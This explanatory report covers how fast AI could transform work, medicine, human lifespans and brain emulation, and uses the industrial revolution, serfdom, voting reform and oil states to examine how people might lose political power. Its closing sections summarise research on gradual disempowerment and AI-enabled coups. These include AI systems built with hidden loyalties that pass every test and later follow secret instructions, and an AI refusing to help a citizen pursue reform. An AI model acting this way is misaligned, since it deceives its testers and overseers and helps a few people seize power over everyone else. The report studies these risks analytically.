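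Slow adoption so far is an equally poor basis for predicting that the transformation will take a long time. Firms have been deciding whether to buy tools that need supervision, and agents that can do a day's work or more have existed for less than a year. An employer who has to check everything an assistant does may gain little from it. If the assistant became reliable enough to work unchecked, the employer might want hundreds, so a modest improvement in AI could cause a large jump in use.

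In under three months, agents went from doing less work than OpenAI's researchers to doing three times as much. Few other workplaces could move as fast, because these researchers had the newest models, expert knowledge and no licensing laws to satisfy. But their experience shows that people can reorganise their work quickly once AI is good enough at it. Hospitals and building firms would still face the legal and physical delays described earlier, and neither the time horizon nor today's adoption figures can measure how long those would last.

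## Biological evidence on how fast human beings themselves could change

Hospitals also have to wait for bodies to heal, grow and age, and neither better software nor new laws can remove that delay. It matters more for changes to people (much longer lives, and altered bodies and minds) than for changes to the economy.

### Predictions from five years to several centuries

Kurzweil's dates are among the earliest. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical chapter about him, he told a festival audience in 2024 that diligent people would reach "longevity escape velocity" by 2029. At that point, medicine would add at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, an idea the biologist Aubrey de Grey wrote about in *Escape Velocity* (2004). Kurzweil also expects people to merge with their machines by 2045. His record on this subject is poor so far. In 2009 he predicted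 that technology could return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024, which did not happen.

Others expect the change to take centuries. In *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond* (2019), the astronomer Martin Rees wrote that redesigning humans with genetic and cyborg technology "would take only centuries", compared with thousands of centuries for Darwinian evolution. He thinks settlers on Mars might be the first to redesign themselves, since they would have good reasons to adapt and would be far from regulators. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said in 2015 that Homo sapiens would probably upgrade itself into something like a divine being within about 200 years.

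The most detailed prediction is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. He guessed that AI could fit biological progress that would ordinarily take 50 to 100 years into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives, by which he means something like a country of geniuses in a data centre. He noted that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, so doubling it again to 150 would be "on trend".

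Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, and many could have been made earlier. Biologists noticed CRISPR, a pattern of repeated DNA in bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He therefore thinks more talent could multiply the rate of discovery by ten or more. He is very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

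His estimate depends heavily on how long each round of patient studies takes. If 50 years of medicine consists of five ten-year rounds, each building on the patient results of the last, then fitting them into ten years requires each round to take two years. Fitting 100 years, or ten such rounds, into five years requires each to take six months.

### From an idea to a treatment

To develop a drug, researchers first choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. They then look for a molecule that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals. Three phases of human trials follow. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II tests whether the drug works, and Phase III checks this in more people. A regulator then decides whether to approve the drug, and patients still have to obtain it.

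Developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) reports that the clinical part alone took a median of 10 years in 2025. Speeding up discovery alone would therefore leave most of the wait in place.

A drug entering Phase I has a 6.7% chance of eventually winning approval, down from 7.9% three years earlier, according to Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024). AI has improved the odds in Phase I but not in Phase II. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, drugs from AI companies have passed Phase I about 80–90% of the time, well above the historical average, but Phase II only about 40% of the time, which is close to average. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends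 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes the same pattern at small firms, with 75% success in Phase I and no advantage in Phase II. Both samples are small. The pattern is probably because AI has become good at designing safe, well-behaved molecules, but people (and AI) still often misunderstand the disease.

If Phase I success rose from 50% to 85% and nothing else changed, the overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to 11.4%. Companies would need about nine candidates for each approved drug instead of fifteen. They would get more drugs for their money, but each drug would take as long to develop as before.

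Clinical development lengthened from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). This is weak evidence against Amodei, because a drug that finished ten years of trials in 2025 entered them in about 2015, long before today's AI. The same article gives the average time to enrol patients as 16.3 months. If each of the three phases took that long, companies would spend about four years finding patients. The gaps between trials also grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Neither delay is fixed by biology, so better organisation could shorten both.

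More effective drugs would also shorten trials, because the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Amodei says trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and confirming that takes a huge study. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months. He thinks drugs that work very well could take about a year from start to finish.

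Covid vaccines were unusually quick to test, though. Many unvaccinated volunteers caught the disease within months, so researchers soon saw a difference between them and the vaccinated volunteers. It would take much longer to find out whether a drug taken at 60 prevents dementia at 80.

Enrolling more people can partly make up for a shorter trial. Suppose a trial enrolls 10,000 people aged about 70, of whom 2% would normally die each year, and gives half of them a drug that cuts their death rate by a fifth. After five years, about 480 people would have died in the untreated group and 390 in the treated one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the trial wouldn't show whether a 40-year-old who took the drug for life would reach 120, or what harm it might do after thirty years. Amodei hopes that better animal and cell models, or simulations, will reduce the need to wait that long,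 but researchers would still have to check the models against people who had grown old.

### The first attempt to make human cells younger

In June 2026, doctors treated the first participant in a trial of cell reprogramming, as Ledford (2026) reported in *World-first*. The method builds on Shinya Yamanaka's discovery that four genes can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. Taking a cell all the way back can cause tumours, so Life Biosciences, a Boston company, leaves out the gene most closely linked to cancer and uses the other three to turn cells back only part of the way.

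Three people with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, received an injection of genes in the eye and then took an antibiotic every day for eight weeks to switch the genes on. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reports that the treatment appears safe and that two of the three show early signs of better vision. An independent safety committee has allowed a tripled dose for the next group, according to *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (红星新闻, 2026).

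Three patients are too few to show that the treatment works, and an eye is much easier to treat than a whole body. Yamanaka published his discovery in 2006, so it took 20 years to reach a patient. If the treatment now spends the typical ten years in trials, it will be ready in about 2036, and only for one eye disease. That makes Kurzweil's date of 2029 look very unlikely.

### How fast lifespans are growing

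Death records show how fast lifespans grow without a treatment for ageing. In the best-known recent analysis, published in 2024, the demographer Jay Olshansky and three colleagues studied the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States. They found that gains in life expectancy have slowed markedly since 1990. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that, at present death rates, only 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys in these places would reach 100.

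Life expectancy is also getting harder to raise. Increasing it from 88 to 89 for women would require death rates about 20% lower. Saving a baby's life can add 80 years, but rich countries have few infant deaths left to prevent. Saving an 88-year-old from a heart attack may add only three or four years before she dies of something else.

Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, reached a similar result by following people born in the same year. Had the old trend continued, people born in 1980 in the leading country would have lived to 100 on average. In their forecasts for 23 rich countries, no generation born between 1939 and 2000 reaches that average. More than half of the slowdown comes from trends in mortality under age five, which are already on record, so it doesn't depend much on the forecasts.

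There is some evidence against a fixed limit on life expectancy. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) studied 450 regions of western Europe. Average gains in life expectancy fell sharply after 2005, but the longest-lived regions kept improving, by about 77 days a year for men and 44 for women in the 2010s. So people can still live longer, but not by very much, since 50 years at that pace would add about ten and a half years to men's lives and six to women's.

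De Grey accepts these data but objects that Olshansky's paper calls radical life extension "implausible" this century without giving a reason to rule out a medical breakthrough. Olshansky and his coauthors do allow for one, writing that people could exceed their proposed limit only if someone develops drugs "that slow biological aging" (quoted in Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed with major gains implausible*, 2024). The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether such drugs will come, which can't be determined from death records. In 2000, the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to reach 150 had already been born. Both thought this would need a breakthrough, probably by the middle of the century.

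Even a sudden breakthrough would take a long time to produce very old people. Statisticians calculate life expectancy from the current year's death rates, so the official figure could jump to 150 within a few years of a cure for ageing. But someone who is 80 in 2026 can't turn 150 before 2096. If Amodei's forecast came true in the 2030s, few people would reach 150 before about the end of the century.

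### Implants and copied brains

People could also alter their minds more directly by connecting their brains to computers. Present implants mostly treat disease or disability. In January 2024, the company Neuralink put its first device into a person, a paralysed man. The device has about a thousand electrodes and let him move a cursor by thinking.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the number of neurons researchers record at once with electrodes rose from a few hundred in 2008 to several thousand, roughly a tenfold increase in 17 years. At that rate, getting from 5,000 neurons to all 86 billion would take more than 120 years. Kurzweil's merger might need only a tiny fraction of them, and AI might design much better devices. But every new implant would need surgery and trials, and healthy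 people would probably want stronger evidence of safety than paralysed patients do.

A more radical possibility is brain emulation, in which a computer reproduces what happens inside a particular brain. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish this from imitating a person's behaviour. An AI trained on someone's diary could copy her style, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would have the memory.

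Mapping and simulating even simple nervous systems has been slow. Researchers published a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, in 1986. Almost 40 years later, computer models reproduced only some of its behaviour, and nobody had recorded more than about half of its neurons at once. Researchers have mapped about one cubic millimetre of the human brain, less than a millionth of the whole, and have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that sample.

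Mapping is the part of brain emulation that AI has helped most. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish, partly because AI now traces most of the cells. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. A map also comes from dead tissue and doesn't show how the cells behave. Researchers need recordings from living brains to learn that, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammals' brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Nobody yet knows which biological details an emulation can leave out.

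By one estimate, fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Slow progress by so few people is weak evidence of what millions of AI researchers could do, so brain emulation might speed up more than drug development. But the AI researchers would still need experiments on living animals to find out which details matter for emulation.

### Changes for adults and changes for children

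A treatment that adults can take may spread quickly. About half of the world's people received a Covid vaccine within a year of the first mass vaccinations. Amodei points out that medicines, unlike many technologies, usually reach wide use once they exist. Price and politics can still limit access. Of the 79 new drugs launched in 2025, 30 were on sale only in China, according to the IQVIA Institute.

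Differences in wealth may matter more to lifespan than the next invention. In 2014, men in the richest 1% of Americans lived almost 15 years longer than men in the poorest 1%. At the pace of life expectancy gains in Europe's leading regions, adding that much to men's lives would take about 70 years. Medical care explains only part of the gap, but an expensive treatment for ageing would probably widen it.

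Some genetic changes might not work in adults, because the genes involved act mainly while the body and brain are developing. Parents would have to choose these changes for their children before birth, so the changes could spread only as new generations replaced older ones.

Suppose every child born from a certain year onwards carries such a change, everyone lives to 80, and the number of births stays the same. One person in 80 has the change after one year, half the population after 40 years, and everyone after 80 years. The table shows how long this takes under other assumptions.

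| Assumption | Years until half the population has the change |
| --- | --- |
| Every newborn has it from the first year | 40 |
| The share of newborns with it rises steadily from none to all over 40 years | 60 |
| Every newborn has it, but nobody dies any more | 80 |

The last row shows that success against ageing would slow the spread of inherited changes, because people without them would stay alive. The times would differ in real populations. Half of the world's people are younger than about 31, so with today's births and deaths the first case would take about 31 years worldwide. It would take about 50 years in Japan, where the median age is about 50.

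These figures assume that parents start using the method as soon as it exists. A few parents might, since Rees doubts that any country could enforce a worldwide ban on this kind of technology. Most would probably want to see how the first children turned out. If they waited until those children were 20 and then all used the method, half the population would have the change 60 years after the first births. AI could shorten the research before those births, but not the time the children take to grow up.

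## What earlier transitions did to wages, freedom and political rights

The industrial revolution in Britain lasted two or three generations, and decades passed before most workers were clearly better off. It matters for AI whether the machines or the laws and politics of the time caused that delay, because people can change laws more easily than they can change what a technology does.

### The British wage pause

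Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, compared output per worker in Britain with the average real wage, which is pay adjusted for prices. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by only 12%. In the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Someone who started work at 15 in 1790 was 65 by 1840. (The name refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as the pause was ending.)

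| Period | Yearly growth of output per worker | Yearly growth of the real wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about 50% in the middle of the nineteenth, and recovered by 1900. While the share was falling, the yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to more than 20%.

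Some workers did far worse than the average. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how machines first raised handloom weavers' earnings and then drove them down. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s but 300 hours by about 1795. Cheap yarn created a boom in weaving, which people still did by hand at home. In the best years, weavers may have earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. By 1806 they earned about 20 shillings a week, and by 1820 about 8, while workers in cotton factories earned about 10 shillings throughout.

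Newcomers to handloom weaving probably pushed pay down before power looms did, although Acemoglu and Johnson mainly blame the looms. Average pay across the cotton industry had fallen by a quarter by 1815, and Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813. Handloom weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and the number of handloom weavers grew from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820.

The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he published a chapter withdrawing that view, and Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress helped to change his mind.

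### Disputes over the wage data

Allen's figure for output relied on earlier work by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who later disagreed with how Allen had used it. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), Crafts puts the rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 at 39%, not Allen's 46%. Estimates of wage growth vary much more. The 12% figure comes from Charles Feinstein, and using Allen's own price index raises it to 18%. Gregory Clark, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, have found much larger gains.

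| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
| --- | --- |
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

In Clark's figures, wages rose faster than output per worker over the whole period. Allen replies that Clark's price index has faults and that even Clark's series contains a pause. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, the leading series all show little or no growth in real wages until well into the 1810s, and historians widely agree that wages grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s. The dispute is therefore more about how long the pause lasted than whether it happened.

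Humphries and Weisdorf's *Unreal wages?* uses payments to people hired by the year, because nobody knows how many days a year most day labourers worked. The number of days also affects living standards. A labourer who went from 250 days a year to 300 at the same daily wage would earn 20% more but have 50 fewer days to himself.

Crafts also doubts that the owners of machines took income from workers. Living standards depend on wages compared with the price of what workers buy, but labour's share of income depends on wages compared with the price of everything the country produces. If cloth halves in price while wages and the price of bread stay the same, a mill worker's wage is worth twice as much cloth to her employer, but it buys no more bread, and she spends most of it on food. After correcting for this difference in prices, Crafts finds that labour's share rose slightly, from 56% in 1800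 to 60% in 1860. Profits grew mainly at the expense of landlords.

If Crafts is right, workers gained little in the early decades mostly because output per worker grew slowly. It rose by only 16% in the 50 years to 1820, while real earnings rose by 12%. That makes the period a poor guide to an AI boom in which output might double within 15 years. Earnings could then fall much further behind output, but there would also be far more income to share.

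The columnist Sarah O'Connor, in *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, thinks wage data are the wrong place to look for lessons because they leave out health, working hours, child labour and independence. Handloom weavers chose their own hours. In 1820 cotton factories paid about a quarter more than handloom weaving, yet many weavers kept working at home. Some had no choice, because factories employed only about 11,000 weavers and preferred women and children, who were cheaper. But historians also think many weavers preferred being poor to working under factory discipline.

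### Why wages eventually rose

In his explanation, Allen assumes that capital and labour were poor substitutes, much like the tasks in the weak-link models of growth. New technology increased the demand for capital, including machines and the houses and streets that growing towns needed. Capital was scarce, so its owners earned high returns. They invested part of their profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with productivity.

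Allen's model, built on these assumptions, reproduces the date of the turn. This is good evidence that the explanation could work, although Allen chose some of the model's numbers to match the division of income in 1770 and 1860. The model also implies that the high profits of the first period paid for the higher wages of the second. A heavy tax on profits in 1810 might have helped workers at once but delayed the recovery, unless the government had invested the money itself.

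Population growth probably made the pause much worse. When Allen removes it from the model, wages keep up with output almost from the start. *Considering the Counterfactual* (2021) attributes the very slow wage growth largely to a surge in population. Before 1760, the population could grow by only 0.4% a year without pushing wages down, but afterwards it could grow by 1.5%. On this account, industry prevented a catastrophic fall in British workers' wages. Population growth cannot be the whole explanation, though, because it was just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising quickly.

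Acemoglu and Johnson add that later inventions gave people new kinds of work. The power loom mostly replaced weavers, whereas railways and heavy industry needed drivers, engineers, repairers and clerks. These new tasks began to matter in the 1830s but became widespread only after about 1850.

### One plague, two outcomes

The Black Death struck regions with different political systems, so it allows a comparison that Britain alone does not. The plague reached Europe in the 1340s and killed perhaps half of its people. Workers became scarce everywhere, which should have helped them. Serfdom, which tied workers to a lord's land and made them owe him labour or payments, faded in western Europe but grew harsher over the next three centuries in much of eastern Europe.

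*The Causes of Slavery* (Domar, 1969) explains why scarce labor can lead to coercion. Suppose land is free and a family can grow ten sacks of grain on its own farm. A landowner who wants to hire the family must offer ten sacks, which leaves him nothing. If the government forbids the family to move, he can give it only the five sacks it needs to survive and keep the other five. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and a landowning class that does not work can exist together, but never all three.

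His main example was Russia, where the government gave land to soldiers who were supposed to live off the work of the peasants on it. After 1552 Russia conquered the Volga region, and peasants left for the better soil there. The soldiers' estates were worth little without workers, so the government gradually stopped peasants from moving. Russian peasants had been free before 1550 and were serfs a century later.

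Domar admitted that his theory did not explain England, where serfdom did not return after the plague even though land had become plentiful. He suggested that English landowners could not unite because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates, while those who had lost few wanted to stop theirs from leaving.

In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner turned this difficulty into a general objection. According to Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018), he denied that the ratio of land to people determined serfdom at all, since the same change in that ratio came before serfdom declined in the west and intensified in the east. Brenner thought the outcome depended on the balance of power between classes. Many western villages had long managed their own affairs and resisted their lords together, while villages east of the Elbe were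 often newer, and lords had more control over them.

Both arguments can be partly right, because a shortage of workers gives lords more to gain from forcing people to work but also gives workers better opportunities elsewhere. An article from the New Economic School combines Domar's theory with a model by Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, in which coercion is worthwhile only if lords can keep workers from reaching those opportunities. Western peasants could often find work in towns. Eastern towns were fewer and weaker, so lords there faced less competition for workers.

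The best statistical evidence covers 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, in 1757. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, found that lords there used more coercion where labour was scarcer. But all these villages belonged to one society in which lords were already dominant. The result supports Domar's account of how dominant lords respond to scarce labour, and it is compatible with Brenner's explanation of why lords were dominant in Bohemia and not in England.

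### Votes as a concession

In 1800 few Europeans could vote, and by 1920 most men could. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that rich rulers gave the vote to poor people, who would probably use it to raise taxes, because the rulers feared revolution and could not prevent it by promising money.

For example, suppose the rich offer each poor family £10 in any year when a revolt looks likely, and a successful revolt would be worth £5 a year to each family. If the poor can organise only one year in ten, they can expect to average about £1 a year, so they should revolt while they have the chance. Giving them the vote removes this reason to revolt because they can then claim the money even in years when they can't organise. If the poor could threaten revolt nine years out of ten, they would average £9 a year, and the rich could keep power by paying them.

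This leads to the surprising prediction that the best-organised workers may get the vote later. Acemoglu and Robinson think Germany is an example. It had the largest socialist party in Europe, and its rulers created a welfare state in the 1880s while keeping elected politicians away from real power. Democracy came only with defeat and near-revolution at the end of the First World War.

In Britain, riots and mass protests preceded the first major voting reform. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced it in 1831, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The 1867 reform, which followed a recession and riots in Hyde Park, raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Another reform in 1884 doubled the electorate.

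Acemoglu and Robinson argue that politicians who extended the franchise were not mainly competing for votes. The Conservatives passed the 1867 reform and lost the next election. They could have foreseen this, because the number of voters grew by 145% in the towns and only 45% in the countryside, where the party was strong. Changing ideals also don't easily explain why Sweden and Germany acted so much later than France, since educated people in all three countries had read the same philosophers.

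The 1832 reform fits the theory less well. In the formal model, extending the vote benefits the poor only if it makes them the majority of voters, but the reform left Britain with 813,000 voters in a population of about 24 million. It may have worked by winning over the middle classes, who might otherwise have led a revolt. Women's suffrage is a clearer exception, and Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values probably explain most of it.

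Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938. They assumed that a revolution in a neighbouring country would frighten rulers, and found that extensions of the vote tended to follow these revolutions. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report similar results for Africa and for Britain's 1832 reform. These studies are better evidence than a few chosen histories, but a revolution abroad can spread hopes and ideas as well as fear. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that wars led to reform, perhaps because governments needed ordinary people to fight.

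Redistribution followed in Britain. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. The Gini coefficient for income, based on poor data, fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901. However, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues later found that democracy does not reduce inequality everywhere. The vote gives poorer people a way to ask for a larger share, but they may not use it or may not succeed.

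### Governments that live on oil

Workers also have influence over a government that needs their taxes. A government that exports enough oil can tax its citizens very little and still pay for soldiers and police. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income. He found some support for the idea that low taxes and generous spending weaken demands for a say in government.

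Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil-rich countries might have been undemocratic anyway. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that rising oil income did not generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil profits that had previously gone to foreign companies. Their reply fits the theory well, since the money has to reach the rulers, but it leaves only a few decades of evidence, and many oil states in those decades were neighbours with much else in common.

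Comparing Norway with Qatar suggests that it matters who holds power when a country finds oil. Norway had universal suffrage by 1913 and struck oil in 1969, so voters already controlled the government when the oil money arrived. In Qatar, the ruling family held power before oil was found. Qatari citizens have high incomes and generous public services but little say over who rules them, while foreigners do most of the work and have no claim to these benefits. According to the "intelligence curse" argument, AI could free governments from depending on their citizens, as oil has done.

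### Does power decide who gains?

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers share in the gains from technology only if it creates enough demand for their labour and they have the power to claim a share. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and the law prevented workers from bargaining together. Acemoglu and Johnson think this lack of power helps explain why wages stagnated, and that unions and wider voting rights later helped raise them.

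The British dates support only part of this claim. Wages were growing steadily by the late 1830s, but most working men in the towns had no vote until 1867, and unions had no secure legal status until the 1870s. Political rights therefore cannot have started the rise, although they may help explain why wages grew faster than output after 1860. Allen's model produces the same shift in wages without including unions or voters. The case that power mattered is stronger for outcomes that wages do not measure, such as whether peasants could leave, how long children worked and who went to school.

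Acemoglu and Johnson also want governments and companies to steer invention away from replacing people and towards giving them new tasks. The economics writer Noah Smith, reviewing their book *Power and Progress* on Noahpinion, was not convinced that innovation needs steering away from automation. One reason for doubt is that cotton-spinning machines replaced human work as thoroughly as power looms did, yet brought weavers the best years they ever had. An official trying to block job-destroying machines in 1780 would probably have started with the spinning machines.

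Power and technology are also hard to separate, because workers got much of their power from being useful. Employers lost money when workers went on strike, and rulers needed men for their armies. Factories and towns brought together large numbers of people who could organise.

### If machines no longer need workers

In Britain, wages recovered because every new mill and railway needed people to run it. Full automation would break that link between investment and wages, as in the economic models described earlier, so a similar recovery might never come. Ricardo made this point in a private letter in 1821, writing that if machinery could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labor".

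Serfdom would be an equally poor guide. Lords forced peasants to work because their labour was valuable. Domar expected serfdom to end in a very crowded country, where hired workers cost hardly more than serfs. He wrote that peasants there "become free provided they stay poor". If cheap machine labour left people with nothing useful to do, nobody would have an economic reason to enslave them, or to pay them even enough to live on.

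People without jobs cannot strike, but they can still revolt, and they would have more to gain. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a revolt is more tempting when wealth is more unequal. Factories that needed no skilled staff might also be easier to keep running after a revolution. A revolt's success would still depend on whether rulers needed human soldiers and police and, if so, whether those forces were willing to stop the crowd.

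People in today's democracies have an advantage over the weavers of 1820, because they already have the vote, legal unions and a welfare state, and would have to keep them rather than win them. Norway has kept them while earning a large income from oil, but it is an imperfect precedent, because most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, and their government still needs them to.

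## Theories of political power when human work is no longer needed

In a democracy, ordinary people influence their government through their work, taxes and military service as well as their votes. Advanced AI could leave them with only the vote. Several writers doubt that the vote alone would protect them for long. These writers disagree about whether ordinary people would lose power gradually or suddenly, and whether that power would go to other people or to AI.

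### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society without anyone seizing it. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to work, fight, govern and create.
2. AI will do all of this better or more cheaply.
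3. Competition will push companies and governments to replace people, and those that hold back will lose out.
4. People who lose influence over one part of society will find it harder to keep their influence over the rest.

They conclude that people could lose influence over all these institutions, perhaps for good. David Duvenaud, a co-author, put the first premise more simply in an interview with Robert Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

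The loss could spread even if nobody intends it. Suppose companies across a country replace most of their staff. The staff lose their wages and can no longer strike. They also stop paying income tax, so the government depends more on the companies and gives them more say over employment law. The companies spend some of their profits on AI-made news and entertainment that favours weaker laws, and many voters come to agree. Weaker laws let more companies replace their staff, and the process repeats.

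People may lose influence even while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win through efficiency, but the people in them let the AI's judgments replace their own, important work could drift away from human values even though a person still approves it.

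Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that nearly all the feedback in this account makes things worse, whereas in real societies people who lose out organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the people AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different laws and institutions. That makes a worldwide, permanent loss of power less likely.

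Kulveit and colleagues expect governments with AI-enhanced security forces to be able to contain a revolt. The examples of resistance also support their argument more than Jedlička's. The machine-breakers did not stop the machines, and the writers could strike because the studios still needed them. The differences between countries are a more serious problem for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, if a country that kept people in charge could survive beside one that did not. If automation made the neighbour's economy ten times as large, the country that kept people in charge might have to automate too or accept the neighbour's terms.

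Some AI safety researchers also object that if AI reliably does what its users want, people could ask it whether they are losing control and what to do about it. They could also own part of the automated economy through ordinary investment funds, and governments could tax the rest. Defenders of the argument reply that most powerful AI would work for companies and governments, which serve people less faithfully than they appear to. For example, an AI might correctly tell a citizen that her government needs radical reform but refuse to help her bring it about.

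### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money, and they can threaten those institutions' hold on power. If AI brings in the money, the first reason disappears. The second weakens too, because people without money find it harder to make demands. Drago and Laine therefore expect rulers to invest less in people, as the rulers of some oil states do. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the state would no longer gain tax revenue by paying for schools.

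Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, the average government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. If governments came to depend on AI companies to a similar degree, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. But Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and treats its citizens very well, so the source of a government's revenue doesn't by itself determine how it treats its people.

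Autocracies with similar resource wealth can treat their people very differently. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, explain such differences partly by the danger of revolt, which gave Oman's ruler a reason to build a welfare state.

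Drago and Laine reply that AI would remove the threat of revolt, because rulers could detect plots early and use cheap drones against uprisings. A ruler who pays for hospitals out of fear can stop once the fear has passed. They conclude that a country probably needs to be democratic already to escape the intelligence curse. Their reply is plausible for dictatorships, but it means accepting that a government controlled by voters can resist the incentive to neglect people.

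Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies usually spend more on their pensions than on schools, and politicians rarely dare to cut pensions. However, pensioners live among workers who pay the taxes and expect to receive pensions later, and there has never been a democracy in which almost no citizens work.

People might not be able to tell from their wages that they were losing influence. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in all twelve industrial economies it covers, technological change that reduced labour's share of income would raise wages. Workers could therefore earn more while employers and governments depended on them less. The paper warns that this could endanger democracy if workers own little capital.

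von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, extends the argument to war. He doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason rulers shared power, since countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. He gives more weight to their need for educated workers and large armies, which led governments to offer political rights to men they wanted to fight. Robots could end both needs. Democracies may also have lasted because they outperformed dictatorships, partly by making better-informed decisions, and AI could help dictators catch up.

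This history explains why people gained rights better than it explains why they would lose the ones they already have.

### Seizing power with AI

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the attempt collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this protection. If a few people controlled AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials, they could seize power without needing others to cooperate, even in an established democracy.

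"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a leader or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could openly replace staff with AI that obeys only the leader. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into its systems, so that military robots passed every test and later followed secret instructions. Or a small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan, develop weapons and break into computer systems until it was strong enough to take over.

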